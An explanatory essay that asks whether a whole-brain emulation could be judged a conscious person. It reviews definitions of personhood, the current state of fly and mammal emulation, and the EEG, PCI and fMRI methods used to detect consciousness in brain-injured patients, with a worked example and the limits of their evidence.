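# Identifying an Uploaded Mind as a Person from Neural and Anatomical Evidence

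## What is being tested: persons, consciousness and emulated brains

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a particular brain into software. Technicians would scan the brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, and a computer would run a model of those cells that reproduces the brain's internal workings as well as its outward behavior. If the brain came from a human being, the running model is called an upload and the human being is its donor. Nobody has made an upload. But doctors already use recordings of brain activity and images of brain anatomy to judge whether a patient is conscious, or whether she is dead, and an emulated brain would have an anatomy and activity of a sort. So it makes sense to ask how much the same kinds of evidence could show about an upload.

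Suppose a woman dies in hospital after agreeing to donate her brain to a laboratory. The laboratory preserves the brain, slices it, images the slices and, years later, starts a program built from the images. Simulated neurons begin to fire. A voice may come out of a loudspeaker. If none does, that proves little, since some conscious patients with brain injuries cannot speak or move either. An examiner has to say whether a person is there, and the laboratory wants to know whether it may switch the machine off.

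### The four questions

The examiner has four questions to answer. Is the upload phenomenally conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be it? Does it have moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake? Is it a person, with the standing of a human adult? And is it the same person as the donor?

Whether something is conscious, whether it matters morally and whether it is a person can have different answers. Most people think a mouse has experiences and that its pain matters, but hardly anyone thinks it is a person. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, separates several of these questions for emulations. A program might reproduce everything a human brain does and still have no experiences, unless functionalism is right. Functionalism is the view that mental states depend on how a system is organized, not on what it is made of. Kent adds that an emulation without consciousness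 presumably has no ethical weight. This is a common assumption, but he also mentions people who think talk of simulated feelings is ill-defined and that what ultimately matters is how the system processes information.

Whether an upload is the same person as the donor is another separate question. If the laboratory starts the program on two machines, both uploads might be conscious and both might be persons, but there are two of them and there was only one donor. Kent allows that some future discovery could persuade people that a person has at most one successor, or that a program on an ordinary computer is never the donor, much as genetics gave people a new way to identify a child's father. An upload could be a person without being the same person as the donor, and only the first three questions are at issue here.

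Enthusiasts tend to answer all four together. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, write that a detailed enough simulated brain would have sensations and self-awareness, might have a claim to human rights, and would keep the donor's identity. They say they take the feasibility of emulation as an axiom and leave the objections to others. The examiner can't adopt that axiom, because it covers most of what she has to find out.

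### What a person is

The most familiar definition of a person comes from John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, in a chapter he added in 1694. He wrote that a person is "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and that can think of itself as the same thing at different times and places. Locke distinguished the person from the "man", the living human animal, so his definition does not require a biological body. He also called "person" a forensic term, one that applies to whoever can own an action and be held responsible for it.

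The American philosopher Mary Anne Warren broke the idea into parts in *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion* (1973). She listed five traits:

- consciousness of things outside or inside oneself, and especially the capacity to feel pain
- reasoning, in the sense of a developed ability to solve new and fairly complex problems
- self-motivated activity, fairly free of genetic or direct outside control
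- the ability to communicate messages of indefinitely many kinds
- a concept of oneself, and self-awareness

Warren did not require all five traits. She thought consciousness and reasoning together might be enough, and her argument needed only the claim that a being with none of the five is certainly not a person. She imagined a space traveler who lands among unfamiliar creatures and must decide whether they are people or a possible source of food. Their biology does not settle the question, and Warren accepted that self-aware robots or computers would be people. She also held that a human being who has permanently lost consciousness is no longer a person, even if the body is alive. Newborn babies have few of the five traits. Critics have long objected to her list for this reason, and it is one reason to distinguish moral status from personhood.

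Locke and Warren were describing moral persons. A legal person is anything that the law treats as a holder of rights and duties, and this status depends very little on mental traits. A company is a legal person even though it has no experiences, and so is a newborn baby, who has no self-concept. A court might therefore find that the upload is not a legal person even if the examiner finds, on good evidence, that it reasons and suffers.

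### How an emulation would be made

The examiner needs to distinguish an emulation from a good imitation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, though, it would probably make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to specify the writer's brain. An emulation would either find the memory trace or report that there was none. Both systems produce outputs like the donor's, but only the emulation produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail.

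Technicians would first preserve the woman's brain by fixing the tissue chemically, which stops decay and holds the fine structure in place. They would then cut it into sections, often only tens of nanometers thick, and image every section with electron microscopes. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue so that microscopes using ordinary light can resolve the synapses, the contacts between neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images of one human brain would fill between 2 and 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes).

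In the next step, tracing, software follows each neuron from section to section and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. Linssen and Koene point out that if memories lie in the pattern of synapses, a missed synapse that nobody corrects could erase or distort a memory, and the upload would wake with a kind of amnesia.

A connectome records which neurons connect to which. It doesn't record how strongly a neuron reacts or whether it excites or inhibits its neighbors, so modelers have to assign those properties from the cells' appearance, molecular labels or recordings. For the dead woman, no more recordings can be made. The assignments can also be wrong. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) relied on software that predicts each neuron's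 transmitter from its image. The software predicted the wrong transmitter for a pair of large cells that inhibit the fly's center for smell memory, so in the model those cells excite it instead.

Then the computer runs the model. It holds a set of numbers for each neuron and updates them in small steps of time. The simplest neuron in common use, the leaky integrate-and-fire unit, has one main number, a voltage V, which follows the rule

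τ · dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + input

The voltage drifts back toward its resting value at a speed set by the constant τ, while incoming signals push it up or down. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the unit fires and resets. Finally, engineers connect the model to a real or virtual body so that it receives something like sights and sounds and its motor signals produce movement.

In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out eleven levels of detail that a brain emulation might require, and people still use their scale.

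| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Functional modules, or brain regions and their connections |
| 3 | Populations of neurons, by their average activity |
| 4 | Individual neurons that fire |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron |
| 6–7 | Also the concentrations of metabolites, transmitters and proteins |
| 8–9 | Also the states of protein complexes and their places in the cell |
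| 10 | Single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, most participants made an informed guess that the necessary level was somewhere from 4 to 6. McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* quotes Jeffrey Brown, an MIT doctoral student who works on brain wiring, as saying that the field has no consensus on what "good enough" means.

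The answer may also depend on what the emulation is for. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) asks whether emulating a brain would also emulate the mind. He finds it plausible that beliefs are defined by their functional role, so an emulation with the right wiring might preserve them. He thinks this is much less likely to be true of experiencing something as green. If he is right, a level of detail that preserves the woman's beliefs and way of reasoning could still leave open whether the upload feels anything.

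### How far emulation has come

Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. Researchers have about ten for the roundworm *C. elegans* and several for the fruit fly. In the mouse, the largest densely traced piece is a cubic millimeter of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample is about the same volume of temporal cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which anyone has recorded more than 90% of the neurons individually and at the same time. They also scored existing brain models on ten dimensions, and no model did well on all of them.

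The wiring of the worm *C. elegans* has been public since 1986, and models of the worm now reproduce some of its basic behaviors. But Davy Deng, an MIT researcher interviewed by the McGovern Institute, says nobody has managed to emulate its brain activity.

Most of the recent argument has been about flies. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to clean itself and ate, beside a display of flickering neurons. Its chief executive posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly". *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the technical account that followed, is far more modest. Events in the virtual world switch on sensory neurons in a model of about 140,000 simplified neurons. The model runs for 15 milliseconds, then software reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body,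 and turns it into orders such as "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers that engineers had already trained to move like a fly carry out the orders. The team set the link between firing and movement partly by hand, and it called the visual system's activity somewhat "decorative" because that activity barely influenced what the fly did.

A forum post, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, objects that the demonstration had none of the roughly 15,000 nerve cord neurons that turn a command into steps in a living fly. It adds that a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have made much the same video. Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington made a similar point with an experiment, described in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. They wired a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body,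 trained a network to translate between them, and the fly walked. The Transmitter says that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, but Eon Systems describes hand-set mappings and controllers trained by imitation. If the company is right, the parallel is loose. On either account, good walking is poor evidence of a good brain model. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report on the field, conceded that the demonstration was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

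The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* is closer to the examiner's problem because it considers whether the program carries the memories or synaptic strengths of one individual. A program that doesn't is a generic model. The foundation, which promotes research on uploading, wants validation to compare the emulation's internal activity with the living animal's, circuit by circuit. For the dead woman, that would mean comparing the upload with whatever recordings her doctors took.

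The newest fly model is better evidence because it includes the comparison that the video lacked. Minnick and colleagues took the wiring of one fly's brain and nerve cord, 172,433 neurons, set every parameter to a value published earlier for a brain model, and trained nothing. In a virtual body, the network reached 95% of 32 odor sources. They then shuffled the wiring, leaving each neuron the same number and kind of connections but different partners. The success rate fell to 18%, so the network's performance depended on which neurons were connected to each other. When they replayed the fly's own leg commands with the senses off, the success rate was 2%.

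The virtual fly was still some way from matching a real one. Only 7 of 15 known neural pathways met the criteria the team had set in advance. The motor neurons set the pace of a ready-made gait, and a stronger signal in the legs on one side turned the virtual fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns toward it. When the network was tested without the body, an odor activated 68% of the cells in the smell-memory center, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, until the researchers weakened one class of synapse. A network can find food even when its electrical activity is very different from a real fly's, and an examiner who watched only behavior would miss the difference.

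Mammal models are larger and cruder. In late 2025, a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo ran a model of the whole mouse cortex, about nine million neurons, on the supercomputer Fugaku. They estimated the wiring from pooled data rather than tracing it in one mouse. The biggest human-scale run took place in 2024. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on a machine with 14,000 graphics processors, covering about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of natural speed. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. An MRI scan can't show individual neurons or synapses, and the model had only a fifth to a tenth as many synapses per neuron as a real human brain.

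There is a simulation the size of a human brain that is loosely based on a particular man, but it is not an upload of him. No human upload exists, nor does the connectome needed to make one. Asimov Press estimates that the first human emulation is a few decades away and that a mouse connectome could take about five years with enough money. The McGovern Institute estimates 10 to 15 years for the mouse.

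### Three things to inspect

Suppose the woman's upload is running anyway. The examiner could measure the host computer's power draw, heat and chip voltages. She could read the program's data, which include the stored connectome, the properties that technicians assigned to each cell, and the numbers that change at every step. Or she could ask about the emulated brain that those data describe, with its cortex and firing neurons.

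When an emulated brain contains a neuron resting at about −65 millivolts, the data contain a number that represents this voltage. The number is typically 64 bits long, although Linssen and Koene mention models that use 8 bits or fewer. The host computer stores the number as a pattern of electric charge in some of its memory cells, and nothing there needs to be at −65 millivolts. If an operator moves the program to a different machine, the charges will be in different places, but the number and the neuron will stay the same.

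Time in the emulated brain can also differ from time in the laboratory. If the upload ran at the speed of the Fudan simulation, an electrical rhythm of ten cycles a second in the emulated brain would take twelve seconds per cycle by the laboratory clock. If the operator pauses the program, the data still describe a whole brain in the middle of a thought, but nothing is happening in it.

Mandelbaum notes in a footnote that a connectome is a representation and that it may be better to speak of an instantiation of one. He sets the matter aside because his argument doesn't need it, but an examiner has to address it, because the same test result can mean different things to a skeptic and a functionalist. The skeptic may say that only the host computer exists and that "the emulated brain" is a way of talking about its data. The functionalist will answer that a running emulation has the organization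 that makes a brain a mind, so the emulated brain is the right thing to examine.

### What a test would have to do

A consciousness test, also called a C-test, is a procedure meant to show whether a system is conscious. Such a test bears directly on the first of the four questions. It bears on the other two at issue only with further premises about what gives a being moral status and what makes it a person.

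Two numbers describe how well the test works. Sensitivity is the share of conscious cases that it detects, and specificity is the share of unconscious cases that it correctly rejects. In an invented example, the test detects 80 of 100 conscious patients, so its sensitivity is 80%. It rejects 90 of 100 unconscious patients, so its specificity is 90%, and it wrongly classifies the other ten as conscious. The two kinds of error are not equally serious. For the woman's upload, a missed case could mean switching off someone who has experiences, while a false alarm could mean paying for electricity to run a program that has none.

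Neither number tells the examiner how likely it is that a system which passes is conscious. That depends also on how likely it was beforehand. Write p for the prior probability, and Bayes' theorem gives

P(conscious | pass) = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

With the figures above, a pass raises the probability to about 89% if p is one half, but only to 47% if p is one in ten. People who disagree about functionalism will start from very different values of p when the patient is a program. The test's sensitivity and specificity for emulations are also unknown, because measuring them requires a group of emulations already known to be conscious or not, and no such group exists.

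## How EEG is used to detect consciousness in a living brain

Researchers can at least begin to check a consciousness test on humans, because most people can say that they are awake, and a sleeper can usually say after waking whether she was dreaming. Researchers record the brains of such people, look for a feature that distinguishes recordings made when they were conscious from those made when they weren't, and then look for that feature in a patient who can't say anything.

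They most often use the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the voltages that currents in the brain produce at the scalp. EEG is cheap, can be used at the bedside, and tracks changes from one millisecond to the next.

### From synapse to scalp

Nearly all of the EEG comes from postsynaptic potentials, the slight voltage shifts that occur when a neuron receives a signal and the synapse lets charged particles into the cell. When a neuron fires, a much larger spike called an action potential travels down its output fiber. *Review on solving the forward problem in EEG source analysis* gives 70 to 110 millivolts for a spike and 0.1 to 10 for a postsynaptic potential. But a spike lasts only about 0.3 milliseconds, and neighboring cells rarely spike within the same fraction of a millisecond. Postsynaptic potentials last 10 to 20 milliseconds, long enough to overlap and add up.

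The shape and position of the cells also matter. The most common neuron in the cortex, the pyramidal cell, has a long branch that reaches toward the surface. When a synapse near the top of this branch lets positive ions in, the fluid just outside becomes slightly negative. Current flows down inside the cell and leaves at a lower point, making the fluid there slightly positive. For a few milliseconds the cell resembles a tiny battery, or dipole. The current returns through the surrounding tissue, and a little of it passes through the skull and scalp.

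One cell's current is far too weak for a scalp electrode to detect, but pyramidal cells stand side by side at right angles to the surface of the cortex, so their dipoles point the same way and add together. Relay cells in the thalamus, deep in the brain, have branches in all directions, so their currents largely cancel out. *Molecular Mechanisms of REM Sleep* notes that these cells contribute little to the field even when they are highly synchronized. The large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum lie in neat layers, but their activity isn't synchronized, and the field they produce is very small.

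*The functional significance of delta oscillations in cognitive processing* names the alignment of the neurons and the synchrony of their dipoles as the two most important influences on the strength of the field. To see how much synchrony matters, suppose that a million aligned cells each contribute one unit of voltage, positive or negative. If they all act in step, the total is a million units. If each acts at random, most contributions cancel and the total is typically about 1,000, the square root of a million. If 1% of the cells act in step and the rest at random, the 10,000 synchronized cells contribute 10,000 units, while the other 990,000 typically contribute about 995.

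So the EEG is a poor measure of how much the cortex is firing. The voltage can rise when neurons fire less, if they fire together, and it can fall when an alert brain is doing many different things at once.

### What the EEG looks like in different states

Clinicians sort the waves by frequency. Delta waves occur 0.5 to 4 times a second and alpha waves 8 to 13 times. A healthy person resting with her eyes closed has alpha waves over the back of her head, and faster, smaller waves replace them when she opens her eyes. In deep sleep, large delta waves dominate. Cortical neurons fall silent and become active together about once a second, so the scalp voltage swings widely even though the cells fire less overall.

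Common anesthetics such as propofol also produce slow waves. At higher doses the recording may alternate between near silence and short bursts of activity, a pattern called burst suppression, which doctors also see in severe coma. Most comatose patients have slow waves that hardly respond to touch or sound. In the worst cases the recording is almost flat, and some countries use that finding when they declare death. In a generalized seizure, huge numbers of cells fire together, so the waves can be larger than at any other time even though the person is unaware of anything.

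Anesthetists and sleep clinics can rely on these patterns most of the time, but an examiner using them can still mistake a conscious person for an unconscious one, or the reverse.

Alpha coma is the standard example of a waking rhythm without any sign of consciousness. After a cardiac arrest or damage to the brainstem, alpha waves dominate the EEG of some comatose patients. A program that measured only the amount of alpha might classify such a patient as awake. A neurologist would notice that the rhythm is spread over the head rather than strongest at the back, and that it doesn't change when someone opens the patient's eyes or pinches her. Propofol can also cause a strong alpha rhythm over the front of the head in people who have lost consciousness.

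A person can be conscious while their EEG shows slow waves. People woken from non-REM sleep, the kind with slow waves, often say they were dreaming. *The neural correlates of dreaming* (Siclari et al., 2017) compared recordings taken just before sleepers reported a dream with recordings taken before they reported nothing. Slow activity was weaker over a region at the back of the cortex before dream reports. An average over the whole scalp could hide that difference. Children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, have large delta waves while they are awake and plainly responding to the people around them.

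The exceptions also occur among the patients whom doctors most need to assess. A patient in a vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, opens her eyes and has periods of sleep and waking but moves only by reflex. A patient in a minimally conscious state shows small, inconsistent signs of awareness, such as following a mirror with her eyes. *Dissociations between spontaneous electroencephalographic features and the perturbational complexity index* (Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from 40 minimally conscious patients, an appreciable number of whom had strong delta and very little alpha, a pattern more common in the vegetative state. The paper also lists conscious conditions in which alpha is weak, including dreaming, ketamine anesthesia, some psychedelic states and locked-in syndrome, in which a fully conscious person can move little more than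 her eyes.

Commercial monitors that reduce the EEG to a single number have similar problems. The bispectral index, which anesthetists use to judge the depth of anesthesia, varies widely between people and between drugs, and it can't reliably distinguish conscious from unconscious patients with brain injuries.

### Sending in a pulse

An alternative is to disturb the brain and measure its response. Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, introduced the best-known measure of this kind, the perturbational complexity index (PCI). They started from the idea that experience is both unified and specific. It is unified because a person sees a whole scene, not separate fragments, and specific because each experience differs from a vast number of others she could have had. They reasoned that a conscious brain therefore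 needs areas that influence one another yet behave differently. If so, stimulating one patch of cortex should set off activity that spreads widely and changes as it spreads.

Researchers don't just measure the complexity of the ordinary EEG because muscle activity, electrical noise, and the combined signals of many unrelated groups of neurons are also complex. Averaging the responses to many identical pulses tends to cancel out activity that the pulses did not cause. The measurement takes five steps.

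1. **Pulse.** An operator holds a magnetic coil against the head and discharges it, which induces a brief current in the cortex underneath. This is transcranial magnetic stimulation. Sixty electrodes record the response, and the operator repeats the pulse around 200 times. PCI uses the first 300 milliseconds of the averaged response.
2. **Source estimate.** Software works back from the scalp voltages to the currents in the cortex. Many arrangements of current would produce the same voltages, so the software needs an extra rule to choose one. Casali and colleagues modeled the head as three nested spheres and used a weighted minimum norm, which favors the arrangement with the least total current after adjusting for the position of each source.
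3. **Binary matrix.** A statistical test compares each current with the background. The result is a table with a row for each source and a column for each moment. An entry is 1 if the source is significantly active at that moment and 0 if it is not.
4. **Compression.** A procedure named after Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv counts the distinct patterns needed to describe the table. A repetitive table needs few, and an irregular one needs many.
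5. **Normalization.** The software divides this count by roughly the count for a random table of the same size and with the same share of ones.

In symbols, L is the number of entries in the table, c is the number of patterns and p₁ is the fraction of entries that are ones. Then

PCI = c · log₂L / (L · H)

H = −p₁ · log₂p₁ − (1 − p₁) · log₂(1 − p₁)

H is the entropy of the table, which equals 1 when half the entries are ones and falls toward 0 when almost all the entries are the same. Without H, a table could score low merely because the pulse activated very little cortex or nearly all of it. For long random strings, c approaches L · H / log₂L, so PCI approaches 1.

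A table with four sources and four moments is small enough to work out by hand. In this example, the pulse lands on source A in each of two brains. In one brain, the activity spreads to B and D and then to C. In the other, all four sources switch on and off together.

| Source | Spreading response | Uniform response |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| B | 0 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| C | 0 0 1 1 | 1 1 0 0 |
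| D | 0 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 0 |

We first write each table as a single string, one column after another. The spreading response becomes 1000110101110010 and the uniform response becomes 1111111100000000. We then cut each string into words from left to right, adding digits to each word until it could not have been copied from earlier in the string. The next digit starts a new word. A copy may overlap the word itself, so a long run of identical digits doesn't add a word for every digit.

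The spreading response needs six words:

1 | 0 | 001 | 101 | 0111 | 0010

The uniform response needs only three, the last of which simply runs out at the end of the string:

1 | 11111110 | 0000000

Both tables have eight ones among 16 entries, so H is 1, and log₂16 is 4. The spreading response scores 6 × 4 / 16 = 1.5, and the uniform response scores 3 × 4 / 16 = 0.75. Both values are far too high for real PCI because the normalization suits long strings, and a real table has more than 100,000 entries. The comparison still holds, with the same amount of activity giving twice the score when the sources behave differently from one another.

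Casali and colleagues showed the effect in a real brain by stimulating one volunteer awake and asleep. PCI was 0.51 while the volunteer was awake. In non-REM sleep, the same pulse produced a short response that stayed near the coil, and PCI was 0.21. A stronger pulse during sleep produced a wave of activity across much of the cortex, but many areas simply stayed active together for a few hundred milliseconds, and PCI was still only 0.23. That last response would have scored high on a measure of how far activity spreads.

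### What PCI found in people

The 2013 study covered 208 recordings from 32 healthy volunteers and 20 patients with brain injuries. Each sleep and drug condition had six volunteers.

| Condition | Range of PCI |
|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 0.44–0.67 |
| Partly sedated with propofol | 0.34–0.42 |
| Non-REM sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| Unresponsive under midazolam | 0.23–0.31 |
| Unresponsive under propofol | 0.13–0.30 |
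| Unresponsive under xenon | 0.12–0.31 |
| Locked-in syndrome (2 patients) | 0.51–0.62 |
| Recovered from the minimally conscious state (6) | 0.37–0.52 |
| Minimally conscious state (6) | 0.32–0.49 |
| Vegetative state (6) | 0.19–0.31 |

The three drugs act on the brain in different ways, but all lowered PCI to about its level in deep sleep. One volunteer scored 0.46 in REM sleep and reported a dream on waking. The two locked-in patients scored like healthy people even though they could communicate only by moving their eyes up and down.

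The healthy groups are well separated, but the patient groups are close. The highest value in the vegetative state is 0.31, and the lowest in the minimally conscious state is 0.32. With only six patients in each group, values from the next few patients could easily overlap. Casali and colleagues called for a larger, independent sample.

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, set out to provide one. They began with a benchmark group of 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries but able to communicate. Each person's own report decided whether a recording counted as conscious. There were three kinds of recording:

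- People who were awake and could say so, including patients with strokes or locked-in syndrome.
- People who were unresponsive during the recording but described an experience afterward. They had been dreaming or under ketamine.
- People in deep non-REM sleep or under midazolam, propofol or xenon who, on waking, reported no experience.

The team looked for the PCI value that best separated the conscious recordings from the unconscious ones. A cut-off of 0.31 did so with 100% sensitivity and specificity. This result is remarkable, especially for the dreamers and the people on ketamine, whose behavior didn't show that they were conscious. But the team chose the cut-off using the same recordings they tested it on, so it may not be as accurate for another 150 people.

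The calibration also depends entirely on people who could report their experience, at the time or later, because researchers have no better way to find out. The "unconscious" recordings therefore come from people who remembered nothing, and midazolam is known for blocking memory. If some of them had experiences that they forgot, PCI missed those experiences, and the mistake doesn't show in its perfect score. The calibration offers no direct support for applying PCI to a being that has never given a trustworthy report, which becomes a serious problem outside the human species.

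Researchers then tested the cut-off on 38 minimally conscious patients who had played no part in setting it, and 36 scored above it, a sensitivity of 94.7%. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, working mostly in Moscow, used the same cut-off in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (2020) and found a sensitivity of 92.3%. In the 2024 comparison with the ordinary EEG, every minimally conscious patient scored above 0.31, including those whose slow waves looked like a vegetative patient's. However, 28 of the 40 patients had already taken part in the 2016 study, so the result is only partly independent.

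Nine of the 43 vegetative patients also scored above the cut-off. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that such patients may have a capacity for consciousness that they cannot express. PCI is meant to detect such cases, but the nine could also be false alarms. Because these patients cannot tell an examiner whether they are conscious, the specificity of PCI in severely injured brains is unknown, even though it did well in healthy sleepers.

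If the operator places the coil over dead tissue, the EEG may show no response, and a low score then reflects the lesion rather than whether the patient is conscious. Operators therefore avoid visible damage, stimulate more than one site and keep the highest score. They also play masking noise through earphones, because the brain would otherwise respond to the coil's clicks. The equipment is expensive and few hospitals have it. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* looks for a substitute in the complexity of ordinary brain activity, partly with a computer model of a brain. Its measures could separate wakefulness from anesthesia, but diagnosing an injured patient is harder.

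### Asking for a response that needs no movement

Unlike PCI, which requires no cooperation, another kind of test asks the patient to perform a mental task. In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006), Adrian Owen and colleagues described a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a traumatic brain injury. They asked her to imagine playing tennis, and later to imagine walking through her home, while a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner tracked changes in blood flow and oxygen in her brain. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* recounts that each request increased blood flow in a different set of brain regions, much as it did in healthy volunteers.

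Critics objected that hearing the word "tennis" might trigger such activity automatically. The usual answer is that an unconscious reaction to a word should fade much sooner than this activity does. To pass, a patient has to understand the instruction, remember it and keep up the task until the examiner tells her to rest, usually several times over. This isn't proof of consciousness, but in healthy people such sustained effort occurs with awareness, and most clinicians accept it as strong evidence.

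A patient with cognitive motor dissociation shows no outward response to commands at the bedside, but commands still change her brain activity. An early large study found the condition in about 10% of vegetative patients, according to *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients*.

It is hard to put a patient on a ventilator in a scanner, so researchers developed versions of the test that use EEG. Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, asked a patient who had been diagnosed as vegetative for 12 years to try to move one hand or the other, and reported EEG evidence that the patient was trying. This method needs careful statistics. In 2011 the same group had reported that 3 of 16 vegetative patients passed an EEG test, but Andrew Goldfine and colleagues reanalyzed the data two years later and argued that the patients' results could not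 be distinguished from chance. EEG recordings drift over minutes, and a program can misclassify the drift as a response if the commands come in long blocks.

Jan Claassen and colleagues, in *Detection of brain activation in unresponsive patients with acute brain injury* (2019), used the EEG test on recently injured patients in intensive care. They told patients to keep opening and closing a hand and then to stop. They used a machine-learning program to identify, from the EEG alone, which instruction the patient had just heard. Some patients who never moved passed the test, and those who passed were more likely to have recovered well a year later. This link with recovery is useful because it doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness. But it could also be explained by differences in brain damage, since patients with less damage are more likely both to pass and to recover.

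*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study so far. Six centers in several countries tested 353 adults with fMRI, EEG or both. Of the 241 who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) passed at least one of the brain tests. Of the 112 who visibly followed commands or could speak intelligibly, 69 (62%) failed.

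Other writers sometimes misreport the first figure. *Can she hear me?* says that up to one in four patients with a vegetative diagnosis may respond in this way, but the 241 patients also included minimally conscious people who showed other signs of awareness. Separating Bodien and colleagues' counts by diagnosis gives a clearer picture.

| Diagnosis at the bedside | Tested | Passed |
|---|---|---|
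| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Minimally conscious, not following commands | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Minimally conscious, following commands or speaking | 77 | 26 (34%) |
| Recovered from the minimally conscious state | 35 | 17 (49%) |

The pass rate rises with each level of behavioral ability, which wouldn't happen if the passes were all noise. But only half of the patients in the bottom row passed, even though they could use everyday objects properly or answer simple yes-or-no questions. In the centers' earlier checks on healthy volunteers, 70 to 100% passed.

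In the study, fMRI and EEG results from the same patients agreed barely more often than chance would produce. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when two tests always agree, was between 0.02 and 0.04. Among the unresponsive patients, 46% of those who had both tests passed at least one, compared with 18% of those who had only fMRI and 13% of those who had only EEG. Bodien and colleagues take this as a sign that using both tests is more sensitive. It may well be, since awareness comes and goes in these patients and a second test can detect it when the first missed it. But a second test also adds another opportunity for a false positive. The centers used strict statistical thresholds to prevent false positives, but their methods differed, and the share of patients with hidden responses ranged from 2% at one center to 45% at another.

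Many of the participants behind the 25% figure had survived for months and had families or doctors who got them to a specialized research center, so the figure is not an estimate for all unresponsive patients.

Researchers are also trying near-infrared light, which can track blood oxygen through the skull with portable equipment. In *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care*, 8 of 23 unresponsive patients and 18 of 19 healthy volunteers showed brain activity when they heard a command. The patients who showed this activity seemed more likely to follow commands visibly within a week, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance. The method is promising but far from validated.

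The American guideline of 2018 and the European guideline of 2020 support using fMRI or EEG to look for hidden responses. But Britain's Royal College of Physicians, in its 2020 guidance, wanted more research before doctors did this routinely.

### What a pass or a fail justifies

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that her patient can understand and follow commands. Among patients who visibly followed commands or spoke, 38% passed the command test, so she can use 38% as its sensitivity. Nobody knows its specificity, so she assumes 95%. By Bayes' theorem, a pass raises the probability to about 88%, while a fail lowers it only to about 39%.

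A fail on PCI is stronger evidence against consciousness. Suppose the doctor thinks there is an even chance that the patient is at least minimally conscious, and again assumes a specificity of 95%. With the sensitivity of 94.7% that Casarotto and colleagues found in 2016, a pass raises the probability to about 95% and a fail lowers it to about 5%. These figures are only as reliable as the assumed specificity, and they apply only if the pulse produced a proper response.

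A pass on the command test justifies treating the patient as someone who can hear and understand. Staff should talk to her, explain what they are about to do, ask about pain and try to set up a way for her to answer yes or no. A pass is evidence of consciousness, memory, attention and deliberate action, but it doesn't show that she can make a complicated decision about her own treatment.

A high PCI means only that the patient's brain can probably sustain consciousness. She might be dreaming or confused, and PCI doesn't measure whether she understands language or is in pain. A high score is still a good reason to repeat the bedside examination, try other tests and be more cautious about stopping treatment.

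The doctor should conclude very little from a failed command test, because the patient may be deaf, asleep, unable to understand the language or too tired to keep imagining tennis for several minutes. A low result on a properly conducted PCI test is real evidence that the patient was unconscious at the time. But the cut-off missed 2 of 38 patients who had shown signs of awareness, and an unconscious patient may later recover.

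*Consciousness in Neurocritical Care Cohort Study Using fMRI and EEG (CONNECT-ME)* reports that about 70% of deaths in neurological intensive care follow a decision to withdraw life support. If doctors wrongly judge that a patient is beyond recovery and stop treatment, her death appears to confirm their judgment. A test's failure to detect consciousness should therefore never be the only reason to stop treatment.

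## What brain anatomy shows about the capacity for consciousness

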